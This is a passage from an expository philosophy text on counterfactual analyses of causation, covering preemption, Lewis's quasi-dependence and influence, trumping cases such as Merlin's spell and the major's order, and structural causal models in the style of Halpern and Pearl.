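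This can happen outside diagrams of neurons. Suppose the seven gunmen were going to shoot the man on Tuesday morning, at the very moment you did, but they saw you and put it off until Wednesday. Your shot then did not shorten his life at all, because without it they would have killed him at the same moment. Paul's definition can still count you as a cause, but only through a chain. Your pulling the trigger caused the bullet to be in the air, since it would not have been there otherwise. The bullet in turn hastened his death, because the others had by then put off their attempt, and without the bullet he would have lived until Wednesday.

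Collins and colleagues rule out this reply by supposing that the neuron's firing does not depend on any stage of the first signal's journey either. With the rocks, we would have to imagine that whenever Suzy's vanished, Billy's sped up just enough to arrive at 1.00 seconds. Yablo mentions a "smart rock" example in which the effect would occur at the same time either way. Jovanović examines a Smart Rock case from Hall and concludes that it remains a good objection even to Lewis's theory of influence, because it lacks the chain found in early preemption.

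If Suzy's rock hits the bottle while Billy's is still in the air, she broke it, whatever Billy's rock would have done otherwise. That verdict isn't strange, even though rocks like the ones in this example don't exist and Lewis might have set the example aside as too strange to test a theory. The verdict suggests that the delay was only a sign that her rock had reached the bottle and his had not.

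### The same throw with Billy absent

Lewis's preferred solution in 1986 used that fact. It compares the original case with one in which Suzy throws an identical rock in the same way at an identical bottle, under the same laws of nature, but Billy has stayed at home. Her rock follows the same path and shatters the bottle at 1.00 seconds. Here the shattering depends on her throw, so the process connecting them is causal. The same things happen between her hand and the bottle in both cases. It would be odd if the process stopped being causal because Billy was throwing a rock nearby.

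This comparison relies on the assumption that causation is intrinsic to a process, meaning that whether a process is causal depends only on what happens within it and on the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. Lewis used this assumption to define quasi-dependence. If an actual process begins with c and ends with e, then e quasi-depends on c if the last event depends on the first in the great majority of processes just like it, under the same laws but in other surroundings. The majority is measured by the variety of the surroundings. Lewis could not require dependence in every case, because some surroundings will contain a backup cause like Billy.

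Billy's throw fails this test because the process it started was never completed. When Billy breaks a bottle by himself, the process includes his rock hitting an intact bottle. Here his rock didn't hit an intact bottle, so there is no complete process from his throw to the shattering to compare with others.

Similar thinking appears in theories that identify causation with a physical connection. According to *The metaphysics of causal models*, some philosophers call this connection "biff", without knowing exactly what it is, and the flying rock provides it for Suzy's throw but not for Billy's. Lewis relied on counterfactuals instead. In his account, a process counts as causal because processes like it show dependence elsewhere, so he did not have to say what the connection consists of. He thought that intuitions about what is intrinsic often get in the way of good theories, and that there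 was only a slight presumption in favour of this one.

Quasi-dependence doesn't require a delay. It gives the same verdict whether Billy's rock is 0.05 seconds or a millisecond behind Suzy's, and even if her rock has been holding his back or his would have sped up without hers. In each case, her throw would have made the difference if nobody else had been throwing. Quasi-dependence also doesn't require a strict standard for events. We can treat Boddie's death as an event that could easily have come a few minutes earlier, and then his dinner doesn't count as a cause.

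Billy's throw counts as a cause only if his rock arrives in time to help break the bottle. If both rocks hit the bottle at exactly 1.00 seconds, both processes are complete, and both throws are causes under quasi-dependence. This is a case of symmetric overdetermination, where Lewis was willing to accept whatever the best theory implied. Real bottles take a little time to shatter. If Billy's rock lands when the glass has cracked but not yet scattered, it is unclear whether his process is complete, but then it is also unclear whether he helped to break the bottle.

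The comparison also works for early preemption. If assassin A shoots the dictator in the same way with B nowhere near, the death depends on her shot, and we don't have to imagine that her bullet vanishes. Even the gun that stops a heart without firing a bullet is no problem, because a death that follows such a shot would usually depend on it. The encyclopedia notes that quasi-dependence can therefore handle preemption without assuming that causation is transitive. This removes most of the reason to say that the falling boulder caused the hiker to walk on. In similar cases with other surroundings, most hikers would have walked on without the boulder.

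Lewis kept chains anyway, because of a case John Etchemendy suggested. Suppose that, by a law of nature, Suzy can never throw without Billy throwing too. Every throw like hers then comes with a backup, so we can't find a comparison in which the shattering depends on the throw. But the laws might still allow a rock like hers to be in mid-flight without Billy's rock behind it. If so, the shattering quasi-depends on her rock in mid-flight, which depends on her throw, and the two steps make a chain. Someone who cannot accept Lewis's verdict on the boulder could drop the chains and lose only this odd case.

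In the case of the man pursued by seven other gunmen, quasi-dependence counts your shot as a cause of his death no matter when the others give up or how soon they would have acted. A no-harm rule built on it would therefore forbid the shot in every version of the case. But quasi-dependence rules out a backup as a cause only because the backup's process is unfinished. Lewis abandoned quasi-dependence when trumping seemed to show that a backup can run its full course and still cause nothing.

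## Trumping: two orders, two spells and a time-lock safe

Suppose it is a law of nature that the enchantment at midnight matches the first spell cast that day. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, and at six in the evening Morgana casts a spell to do the same. Nobody else casts a spell that day, and at midnight the prince turns into a frog. So Merlin's spell transformed the prince and Morgana's did not, though hers would have done so if Merlin had cast none. In *Trumping Preemption*, Schaffer (2000) presented this as a new variety of preemption and used it to argue that the existing counterfactual theories of causation were inadequate.

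*Causation as Influence* adds a case from ordinary life, which Lewis credits to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders and advance. They know that if the orders conflict, they must obey the major, who has the higher rank. Lewis concludes that they advance because of the major's order, not the sergeant's.

In both stories the backup seems to do everything it would have done if it had been the cause. Morgana finishes her spell, and the soldiers hear the sergeant's order. Collins and colleagues reduce the pattern to two neurons that stimulate a third. Each signal is either positive or negative, and when two arrive together, the third neuron fires with the polarity of the stronger one. If both are positive, the third neuron fires positively, as it would have if either signal had arrived alone, but many people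 judge that only the stronger signal made it fire.

### Nothing cut off and nothing hastened

The soldiers would have advanced even without the major's order, and the prince would have become a frog even without Merlin's spell, so by the but-for test neither the major's order nor Merlin's spell caused the outcome. The repairs to the test that worked for the assassins and the rocks don't help here.

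A chain of dependence needs an intermediate event that comes after the backup has dropped out, but the sergeant never drops out. If the major's voice had faded before it reached the soldiers, they would still have heard the sergeant and advanced. In the spell example, Lewis stipulates that nothing happens between a spell and its enchantment, so there is no intermediate event to use as a link.

Treating a later effect as a different one does not help here, and neither does counting whatever hastens an effect as a cause, because removing the cause would not delay the effect. The soldiers would have advanced at the same moment and in the same way without the major's order, and the prince would have turned into the same frog at midnight without Merlin's spell.

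That leaves quasi-dependence, which compares a process with others just like it in different surroundings. It gives the right answer about the major, because soldiers who hear only a major shout "Advance!" advance because of his order. But soldiers who hear only a sergeant advance because of the sergeant's order, and his shout, the sound in the air and the soldiers' hearing it are the same whether or not a major is shouting too. So quasi-dependence also counts the sergeant as a cause, and it counts Morgana as one for the same reason.

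All this assumes that the major's order does not interfere with the sergeant's. Lewis admits that it might, perhaps because hearing the major puts a block in a soldier's brain that stops the signal from the sergeant's order. The backup would then be cut off, as in early preemption. But nobody knows whether such a block exists, and Lewis argues that a case without one is at least possible, since for all we know it is actual. The spells avoid this doubt because they are stipulated to work without intermediate events, so there is no process to interrupt.

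### More trouble for quasi-dependence

In the shorter version of *Causation as Influence*, Lewis gives trumping as his only reason for abandoning quasi-dependence and says that one reason is enough. The longer version gives four more, which matter because someone who doubts that trumping is possible might otherwise return to quasi-dependence.

The first, which Lewis takes largely from Paul, changes the laws of nature so that flying objects sometimes make small random jumps. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that are exactly alike, and Suzy's breaks the bottle. One series of events consists of Billy's throw, the flight of his rock until just before it reaches where the bottle stood, the impact of Suzy's rock, and the shattering. In a second series, Suzy is absent, and Billy's rock jumps the last little distance and breaks the bottle. The two series are intrinsically alike. The shattering depends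 on Billy's throw in the second, so it quasi-depends on his throw in the first, and Billy wrongly counts as a cause. A defender could require a process to follow a single rock from start to finish. That would deal with rocks, but it is hard to see how to extend it to processes in which no single object travels from cause to effect.

Another reason comes from occasionalism, the theological view that God is a third party to every causal connection in nature. If it were true, whether one event caused another would always depend on something outside the two events and the process between them. Lewis thinks occasionalism is false but possible, and he wanted an analysis of the concept of causation, which has to fit possible worlds as well as the actual one.

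The remaining two reasons rest on everyday cases in which one event prevents another, not on strange laws. In an example from Hall, Billy, a fighter pilot escorting a bomber, shoots down an enemy interceptor that would have shot the bomber down, and the bomber destroys its target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot. But if the interceptor had been about to receive a radio order to return to base, the bombing would not have depended on his shot, even if everything between the shot and the bombing had been the same. So the connection is not intrinsic to the process. Billy's shot matters because it prevented an attack. In such cases there often isn't even a process to compare, since little happens between the fall of the interceptor and the fall of the bombs.

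These ordinary cases are the strongest of the five reasons, but they count against quasi-dependence only as a complete theory. It still handles processes like a thrown rock well.

### Influence

Lewis replaced quasi-dependence with a relation he called influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as part of a fairly radical revision of his theory. He had already agreed to count an event as a cause if, without it, the effect would have occurred at a different time. He saw no reason to single out time, so he added differences in manner. He then allowed for the same differences in the cause, so we ask what would have happened if the major's order had been different, as well as what would have happened without it.

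The definition uses the notion of an alteration. An alteration of an event is either a version of it, specified down to the exact time and manner, or a similar event specified just as exactly. We therefore don't have to decide whether a postponed seminar is the same event or a different one, since it is an alteration either way. For distinct actual events C and E, C influences E if and only if:

- there is a substantial range C₁, C₂, … of different, not-too-distant alterations of C, including the actual one;
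- there is a range E₁, E₂, … of alterations of E, at least some of which differ; and
- if C₁ had occurred, E₁ would have occurred; if C₂ had occurred, E₂ would have occurred; and so on.

C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E. Lewis compares tracing influence to exploring a complicated machine by wiggling one part after another and watching what else moves.

If we change only the major's order, the soldiers' response changes. Had he shouted "Take cover!", they would have taken cover, and had he shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated. If we change only the sergeant's order, the soldiers still advance. The spells work the same way. If Merlin had cast a king-to-kangaroo spell, the king would have become a kangaroo at midnight. If Morgana had cast a queen-to-goanna spell at six, the prince would still have become a frog and the queen would have been safe.

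Influence also distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's when their rocks are so close together that removing hers would hardly change the shattering. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

### What if the sergeant had shouted first?

The soldiers' case seems less clear-cut if we change the timing of the orders as well as their content. Suppose the soldiers set off as soon as they hear any order.

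| Change to what happened | What the soldiers do |
|---|---|
| The major shouts "Retreat!" | Retreat |
| The sergeant shouts "Retreat!" | Advance, as before |
| The major shouts "Advance!" a second earlier | Advance a second earlier |
| The sergeant shouts "Advance!" a second earlier | Advance a second earlier |
| The major shouts "Advance!" a second later | Advance at the same time as before |
| The sergeant shouts "Advance!" a second later | Advance at the same time as before |

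The officers differ only in the first two rows. Either could have started the advance sooner, and neither could have delayed it by shouting late. So the sergeant has some influence on the advance, and if any influence is enough for causation, he is a cause.

Lewis saw the same problem with the rocks. If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first, so some alterations of his throw would have changed the shattering. Lewis says we should set such alterations aside as "too distant" when comparing Billy with Suzy. But by most standards, shouting the same word a second earlier is a smaller change than shouting a different word. If we exclude the early shout and keep the different order, we need a measure of distance that explains why, and Lewis doesn't give one. We could exclude any change that would turn the backup into the cause, but then we would have to know which officer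 was the backup before applying the test.

Lewis hoped that the vagueness of "not too distant" would match the vagueness of our concept of causation. In one of his examples it does. A fielder catches a ball flying towards a high, thick wall with a window behind it. We can say that the catch kept the window from breaking, because the ball never reached the wall, or that it didn't, because the window was safe anyway. Lewis says we hesitate because we are unsure whether to consider far-fetched alterations in which the ball clears the wall or smashes through it. But he thinks the soldiers clearly obey the major, so in their case the standard is vaguer than the judgement it is meant to match.

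The influence account also counts many trivial things as causes. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, observes that a hound baying in the distance presumably makes some tiny difference to when and how a murder happens. Lewis replies that influence comes in degrees, so one thing can be much more of a cause than another. The degree depends on how many alterations there are, how far they are from what happened, and how much the resulting effects differ. He offers no way to combine these three factors into a single ranking. Suppose a drummer sets the soldiers' pace. Every change in his rhythm would change how they advance, whereas the major has only a few orders to choose from. The drummer may then have more influence on the advance than the major, even though he did not affect whether the soldiers advanced.

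Anything that delays a death still counts as one of its causes, such as the surgeon who kept a dying man alive until Friday. Lewis accepts this and says the same of the doctors who treated the outlaw Ned Kelly's wounds before he was hanged.

Simon Keller raised the different objection that influence can miss a cause. Suppose the sergeant is better placed than the major to see danger, and the soldiers know it. Both officers shout "Retreat!". The soldiers infer from the sergeant's order that they are in danger, and they retreat because of him. If he had shouted anything else, they would have inferred no danger and obeyed the major, so they would have retreated anyway, and changing the sergeant's order seems to make no difference to what they do.

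Lewis replies that we should hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is one of the exceptional times when it is best to obey the sergeant. Then a different order from the sergeant would have produced a different response. Lewis concedes that the soldiers would not have had this thought if the order had been different, but says we can still suppose that they did. His reply gives the right verdict, but it means that we have to know which officer the soldiers decided to obey before we can tell whose order influenced them.

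### A safe that locks at midnight

Some philosophers deny that trumping is a third pattern. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, argues that every case, once we fill in the details, is either early preemption or a kind of overdetermination. Her main example replaces the spells with a remote-controlled safe that responds to the first lock command of the day but does not lock until midnight. Remote A sends a lock command at 6 a.m., remote B sends one at noon, and the safe locks at midnight.

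How to classify this case depends on when it is fixed which command counts. On what Bernstein calls the early-decision reading, this happens at 6 a.m., so A's command is active from then on and B's is inactive from the moment it arrives. The circuit might, for instance, switch off any later command to save energy. A's command then disables B's long before the safe locks, which makes this an unusual case of early preemption.

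The disabling is easier to see in a variant where the safe obeys the latest command of the day and can receive at most two. A's command becomes active at 6 a.m. and starts a process that would run until midnight. B's command arrives at noon and disables A's, which stops the process.

Chains of dependence can handle the early-decision reading if the safe erases B's command at noon. At 1 p.m., the stored record of A's command is then the only thing that will make the safe lock. The record depends on A's command and the locking depends on the record, so there is a chain. But Bernstein generally assumes that the second command would take effect if the first somehow failed. In that version, deleting A's record at 1 p.m. would not stop the safe from locking, so there is no chain through the record. Quasi-dependence gives the right answer in both versions, since B's process never reaches the lock.

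On the late-decision reading, the safe stores both commands and checks their times at midnight. Bernstein argues that this is much closer to overdetermination:

1. Both commands are in place at midnight, and either would have been enough to lock the safe in exactly the same way.
2. B's command makes no difference to how the safe locks. If it did, say by adding a beep, it would be a joint cause of what happened.
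3. It makes no difference because of how the safe works. Nothing in B's process, up to midnight, marks it out as inferior to A's.
4. If the safe failed to check the times, the two commands would plainly overdetermine the locking.

So only the rule distinguishes the two commands, and Bernstein points out that bare rules don't distinguish the other patterns. Early and late preemption differ from overdetermination in how far the processes get.

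One could extend her argument, because a real circuit cannot compare two times and move a bolt in the same instant. It reads both commands, passes one on, and then the bolt moves. B's command gets no further than the comparison. So a real safe that checks at midnight is arguably another case in which the backup is cut off, though very late in the process. The same may be true of the soldiers if they decide whom to obey before they move.

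### A funny sort of cause

Bernstein proposes a category between preemption and ordinary overdetermination, which she calls asymmetric overdetermination. An event belongs to it if its process reaches the effect when the effect occurs, and it could have produced the effect in exactly the same way had its contribution not been stopped after the fact. On this view the two commands are not on a par, because only A's actually contributes to the locking. B's would have contributed had it not been stopped, and its complete process is enough to make it "a funny sort of cause".

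Bernstein illustrates the idea with a course that has one place left. Suzy requests it at 6 a.m. and Billy at noon. At midnight the registrar's computer compares the times and enrols Suzy. It seems wrong to say that Billy's request caused the course to fill as much as Suzy's did. Bernstein thinks it is also wrong to call his request irrelevant, because it reached the computer and, without Suzy's, would have filled the place at the same moment.

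The example is less like the safe than it looks. The safe would have locked in the same way whichever command took effect, but without Suzy's request the place would have gone to Billy. If the effect is that Suzy is enrolled, it depends on her request, so there is no redundancy. There is redundancy only if we describe the effect as the place being filled, without mentioning who fills it.

Bernstein denies that she is merely renaming trumping. Defenders of trumping say that B's command did not cause the safe to lock, while she says that in a way it did. Her reason is that the command's process was complete, but someone who thinks a cause must actually contribute to its effect has little reason to think that is enough.

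She treats the soldiers the same way. In a version she quotes from Schaffer, the officers stand in front of a corporal, who can see that the major is there. She assumes the listeners know in advance to obey the major if he shouts, so the sergeant's order is inactive from the start and the case is early preemption. If the officers are out of sight and the soldiers decide whom to obey only after hearing both, the sergeant's order is an asymmetric overdeterminer.

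### Advancing rather than retreating

Bernstein says that Hitchcock and also Paul and Hall go further and argue that trumping is simply overdetermination. Paul and Hall had earlier reported, with Collins, that many people single out the stronger neuron's signal as the only cause.

Hitchcock approaches the question through the idea, which Schaffer shares, that causal claims are contrastive. The claim that the major's order caused the advance is incomplete. The full claim would be that his ordering an advance *rather than something else* caused the soldiers to advance *rather than do something else*. Specifying these alternatives in two different ways shows how much they matter.

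| Contrast | The major's order | The sergeant's order |
|---|---|---|
| "Advance!" rather than "Retreat!" | Made the soldiers advance rather than retreat | Made no difference |
| "Advance!" rather than silence | Made no difference | Made no difference |

In the first row only the major made a difference, and the but-for test is enough to show it. The second row has redundancy, but the officers are alike, as in overdetermination. Trumping requires both redundancy and an asymmetry between the candidates, and neither row has both. A sceptic can therefore say that trumping seems to be a separate pattern only because we take the redundancy from one comparison and the asymmetry from the other. Lewis's account of influence combines the same two comparisons, since he treats a contrast as a restriction on which alterations are relevant.

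The soldiers' case has another weakness. Their rule is to obey the major when the officers' orders conflict, but here the orders agree, so the soldiers might just as well be obeying both officers as the major alone. The spell case avoids this problem because the law about the first spell of the day applies whether or not later spells agree with it.

### What defenders of trumping can say

The sceptics' best argument draws on Schaffer's own work. In *Overdetermining Causes* he argues that when two rocks break a window together, each throw is a cause, partly because a complete process connects it to the shattering. He considers such a connection nearly sufficient for causation. If a complete process also connects the sergeant's order to the advance, it seems he should count that order as a cause too.

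He can still say that only Merlin is a cause, because he thinks that a complete process is best understood as a sequence of events that falls under laws. The law in Merlin's world connects midnight's enchantment with the first spell of the day, and Morgana's spell was not the first. So no law connects her spell with the frog, and her process is incomplete even though nothing interrupted it. But to say this, he has to give up the usual description of trumping, in which both processes are complete.

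Defenders can also appeal to what we use causes for. Schaffer says we use them to predict, explain and control effects, and to hold people responsible for the effects they cause. When two rocks hit a window together, each serves these purposes well. For example, throwing either one harder would have made the window shatter more forcefully. The sergeant's order serves these purposes badly. Changing it would not have changed what the soldiers did, unless he had shouted early. Nor can we safely predict an advance from his order, because the major might have ordered a retreat. The sergeant's order differs from an ordinary overdeterminer in these ways even if both orders reach the soldiers' ears.

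Bernstein objects that no law of nature operates by letting two processes finish and then giving one priority. A defender can reply that Merlin's law involves no waiting, since it relates what happens at midnight to what happened earlier. Only a machine would have to check the times, and Schaffer's example contains no machine. Bernstein does apply her two readings to the spells, but only by treating each spell as the start of a process, and Lewis had stipulated that there is no such process.

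The case for a third pattern therefore rests mainly on examples involving magic. Schaffer doesn't see this as a drawback, because he thinks any child has clear intuitions about what spells cause. Bernstein finds such intuitions too shaky to support conclusions. In 1986 Lewis was happy to let his theory decide cases involving a law by which one event produces another with nothing in between, but by 2000 he was revising the theory to fit Merlin and Morgana. Someone who prefers his earlier attitude can treat trumping as a far-fetched possibility and classify cases with real devices and soldiers by finding out where the backup process stops.

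### Is the sergeant to blame?

Suppose the order was to shoot a prisoner. The major and the sergeant shout "Fire!" together, and the squad kills him. Whether the sergeant caused the death depends on how we classify the case.

| View | Did the major cause the death? | Did the sergeant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trumping is preemption | Yes | No |
| It is overdetermination, and each overdeterminer is a cause | Yes | Yes |
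| It is overdetermination, and only the two orders together are a cause | Not individually | Not individually |
| It is asymmetric overdetermination | Yes | Yes, in a weaker sense |

If trumping is preemption, the sergeant is in the same position as Ben, whose poison never harmed Oscar. We can blame the sergeant for trying to have the prisoner killed, but he did not cause the death. The major can't excuse himself by saying that the squad would have fired anyway.

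If the case is overdetermination, it matters whether each overdeterminer is a cause. Schaffer argues from responsibility that each is. When two vandals break a window together, no judge would accept "I didn't do it" from either of them. He also quotes the legal scholar A. M. Honoré, who finds it clear that if two huntsmen independently shoot and kill someone at the same moment, each is responsible for the death. Louis Loeb, however, thought it unclear whether either of two assassins in such a case has killed the victim. Schaffer says that if only the two acts together are a cause, we can blame each vandal for an attempt at most. Applied to the squad, that would mean we could blame neither the major nor the sergeant for more than an attempt, which is a good reason to reject the third row.

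The sergeant's case is harder than the vandal's because his order had no effect on what the squad did. Bernstein's view fits our uncertainty about him, but a rule against causing death must either cover him or not, so whoever writes it must say whether a funny sort of cause is enough. We may well think the sergeant as bad as the major, since he gave the same order and presumably wanted the same result. But that judgement is about his intentions, and it would be the same if the squad hadn't heard him.

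A rule built on influence forbids the major's order and permits the sergeant's, as long as we ignore small changes in timing. But it gives this result only if there is some other order that the squad would have obeyed. Bernstein's *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination* describes effects that hardly vary with their causes, such as an alarm that sounds the same whether one or two rocks break the window. She regards trumping as overdetermination of an effect like this, and concludes that an account based on influence handles trumping less well than people had thought.

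The difficulty arises if the squad responds only to "Fire!" If the major had shouted something else, the squad would have obeyed the sergeant and the prisoner would still have died. Apart from timing, which doesn't distinguish the officers, neither order now influences the death, so the rule permits both. If the squad had also learned to obey "Hold your fire!", the rule would forbid the major's order, even though he shouted the same word and the same men fired.

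## Structural causal models: writing the intermediate events into the case

Whether the major caused the prisoner's death came to depend on which other orders the squad would have obeyed, which the story doesn't specify. In a structural causal model, we have to write such details down. The model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that describe how the variables depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the method to the social and biomedical sciences of the 1930s and 1940s, and its modern form to computer scientist Judea Pearl's 2000 book. Most work on counterfactual theories of causation now uses this method.

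The bottle needs five variables. Each is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

- ST: Suzy throws
- BT: Billy throws
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle
- BH: Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact
- BS: the bottle shatters

ST and BT are both 1, for reasons outside the model. The equations fix the rest:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Each equation stands for several counterfactuals. The second, for instance, implies that Billy's rock would have hit the intact bottle if and only if he had thrown and Suzy's rock had not hit it. The equations must not be circular, which makes late preemption awkward to model because the effect itself stops the backup. BS already depends on BH, so BH cannot also depend on BS. The equation for BH therefore uses Suzy's hit in place of the shattering.

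To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, we replace its equation with that value and leave the other equations alone. Pearl calls this a surgical intervention, and it resembles the small miracle in Lewis's recipe. If we set SH to 0, Suzy has still thrown, because ST does not depend on SH.

### Billy's rock still doesn't hit

Joseph Halpern, who had developed earlier definitions with Pearl, simplified them in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The modified definition repeats the but-for question while holding chosen other variables at their actual values. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, set out its three conditions. X = x is a cause of an effect if and only if:

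1. X = x and the effect both actually hold.
2. There is some other value x′ for X, and some set W of other variables, such that if we set X to x′ and hold every variable in W at its actual value, the effect does not hold.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

X can be one variable or several. W can be empty, in which case the second condition is the but-for test.

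| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why Suzy's throw is a cause. If she had not thrown, and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived. No row shows this kind of dependence for Billy's throw, because the shattering would depend on his throw only if we held SH at 0, and SH was actually 1.

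Halpern and Pass admit that holding variables fixed looks ad hoc at first, but they defend it with an example about loans. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a lender's decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find the effect through salary alone, we vary gender and hold perceived reliability fixed. Holding BH fixed likewise isolates the path from Suzy's throw through her own rock.

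### The same story without the hits

Now suppose we list only the two throws and the shattering. The single equation is BS = ST or BT. If we set either ST or BT to 0 and hold the other at 1, the bottle still shatters. It survives only if we set both to 0. By the modified definition, the pair of throws is a cause, but neither throw is a cause by itself.

This is the same model as the one for two rocks that hit at the same instant. Halpern says that the things we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, which is a fair description of two rocks that both did the damage. But here it makes Billy's throw as much a part of the cause as Suzy's, although the glass was already broken when his rock arrived.

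The short model contains no false counterfactuals, but it omits BH. If we add only SH, the shattering is still overdetermined. If we add only BH, with the equation BH = BT and not ST, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Whether the model singles out Suzy's throw as the cause therefore depends on whether we include a variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle, which it never did.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, questions this move using the case of a victim who drinks two poisons at noon, one that kills within an hour and one that takes between one and two hours. To get the right verdict as we did with the bottle, we need a variable for whatever the slow poison does to a body just before death, but nobody who judges that the fast poison killed the victim is thinking about physiology.

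His second worry applies to the bottle too. BH is 0 if Billy's rock misses or if the bottle is already broken when his rock gets there. In fact the bottle was already broken. But when we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw and BH is still 0, we quietly switch to imagining that Billy's rock misses, since a bottle that was already broken could hardly survive. Hitchcock does not consider either worry decisive.

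His alternative uses one variable for whether the victim is dead at one o'clock and another for whether he is dead at two. Being dead at one depends on the fast poison alone, so the but-for test identifies the right poisoner. This is L. A. Paul's idea about hastening in another notation, and like hers, it works only if the two poisons would kill at different times.

Either poison alone would have left the victim dead at two, so for that effect Hitchcock adds defaults, the values we expect if nothing interferes. A living person stays alive by default, and a dead one stays dead. Hitchcock applies the but-for test as long as no variable on the way from cause to effect leaves its default while those before it keep theirs. Given that the victim is dead at one, he is dead at two by default, with or without the slow poison. The test therefore applies to the slow poison, and by that test it is not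 a cause. The test doesn't apply to the fast poison, because without it the victim would have been alive at one and dead at two, which is a departure from the default. Here Hitchcock uses a looser test that allows us to suppose the slow poison was absent, and by this test the fast poison is a cause.

### One variable's difference between early and late preemption

We can describe the two assassins in the same notation. Let AF mean that A fires, AH that her bullet hits the dictator, BR that B is ready to shoot, BF that B fires, and D that the dictator dies. In the original story, B gives up when he sees A fire. In the late version, he keeps watching and fires unless her bullet hits.

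| | Early preemption | Late preemption |
|---|---|---|
| A's bullet hits | AH = AF | AH = AF |
| B fires | BF = BR and not **AF** | BF = BR and not **AH** |
| The dictator dies | D = AH or BF | D = AH or BF |

The backup's variable depends on an early stage of the main process in the model of early preemption, and on the last stage in the model of late preemption. The models are otherwise the same.

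This is why Lewis's chains work for early preemption but fail for late preemption. If we set AH to 0 and leave AF at 1, BF stays at 0 in the early model but becomes 1 in the late one, so the dictator lives only in the early model.

The modified definition treats the two models alike. If we set AF to 0 and hold BF at 0, the dictator lives in both. This test doesn't require us to imagine a bullet vanishing in mid-air. B's readiness is not a cause in either model, because A's bullet kills the dictator whatever value we give BR.

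### A railway switch

An engineer stands by a switch as a train approaches. She flips it, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when and how it would have arrived otherwise. Beckers (2026), who takes the example from Hall, says in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that most philosophers think flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive.

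Let F be the flip, R the train taking the right-hand track, L the train taking the left-hand track, and E its arrival. Then R = F, L = not F, and E = R or L. If we set F to 0 and hold L at its actual value of 0, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so by the modified definition the flip caused the arrival.

The assassin case can have the same equations as the switch case. Hitchcock's model of early preemption has no variable for the backup's readiness, and if we drop that variable, BR, from our model, we get AH = AF, BF = not AF, and D = AH or BF. These are the switch equations with different letters, and the actual values match too. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore give the same verdict on the assassin and the engineer.

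Even if we kept BR, we could make the two models match again by adding a variable to the switch model for whether the left-hand track is clear.

A more promising answer is to restrict which variables a model can use. Hitchcock requires that the values of a single variable exclude one another logically or conceptually, and that different variables stand for distinct events. He therefore rejects a model of early preemption that uses one variable for which of two people poisoned the coffee, since both could have done it. But a train can't be on two tracks at once, so a single variable can represent which track it takes. In that model, we can't remove the flip and leave the train on no track at all, so the flip no longer counts as a cause. This works well for the switch, but Hitchcock's requirements don't clearly forbid a separate variable for whether the left-hand track is empty at noon, and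 with that variable the flip counts as a cause again.

The boulder that makes the hiker duck causes the same trouble. Suppose we include a variable for the boulder's being a metre from his head, hold it fixed, and take away the boulder's fall. He never sees the boulder fall, so he doesn't duck, and it hits him. The fall then counts as a cause of his walking on, but not if we leave out that variable. Hitchcock in 2001 called this reasoning "correct, but bizarre". Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, ask why it is any more bizarre than the reasoning about the bottle, where Billy throws with perfect aim, nobody else throws, and his rock somehow doesn't hit.

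Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causality than the equations, and added a theory of what normally happens. In a later version, the test for causation considers an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as the actual one, and situations that break the equations are less normal. A situation in which the train takes neither track breaks the equations, so the flip is no longer a cause.

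Unfortunately, so does a well-aimed rock that misses an intact bottle. Andreas and Günther point out that, with this addition, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself under the modified definition. The only normal way to save the bottle is for neither child to throw, so the cause is the pair of throws, including Billy's. The addition therefore keeps the engineer from counting as a cause, but the definition no longer solves the preemption case.

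### The major and the sergeant, modelled twice

Let M be the major's order to advance, S the sergeant's, and E the soldiers' advance, each either 0 or 1. The soldiers advance if the major orders it, or if the sergeant orders it and the major does not. This condition, "M, or S and not M", is true in exactly the same cases as "M or S", which is the equation for two rocks that hit at the same time. The equation therefore does not give the major priority, though its wording seems to. As a result, the modified definition counts the two orders together as the cause and treats the officers alike.

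Halpern and Pearl (2005) gave the officers a third option. Each can order an advance, order a retreat or say nothing, and the soldiers follow the major unless he is silent. The soldiers would now have retreated if the major had ordered a retreat, so his order to advance passes even a plain but-for test, with nothing held fixed, and the sergeant's order fails the modified definition.

The 2005 definition needed more than this because it sometimes allowed us to hold variables at values they did not actually have. We could suppose that the major was silent, in which case the sergeant's order would make a difference. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a variable for whether the sergeant's order takes effect. In the actual case it doesn't, because the major has spoken. Their definition required that the soldiers still advance when this variable is set to its actual value. If the major is silent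 and the sergeant's order still has no effect, the soldiers stay where they are, so the sergeant's order no longer counts as a cause.

This variable's effect is easiest to see if we return to yes/no orders. Let SE represent whether the sergeant's order takes effect. Then SE = S and not M, and E = M or SE. If we hold SE at 0 and silence the major, nobody advances, so the major's order is a cause under the modified definition too. But SE = S and not M has the same form as BF = BR and not AF, so adding the variable has turned trumping into early preemption.

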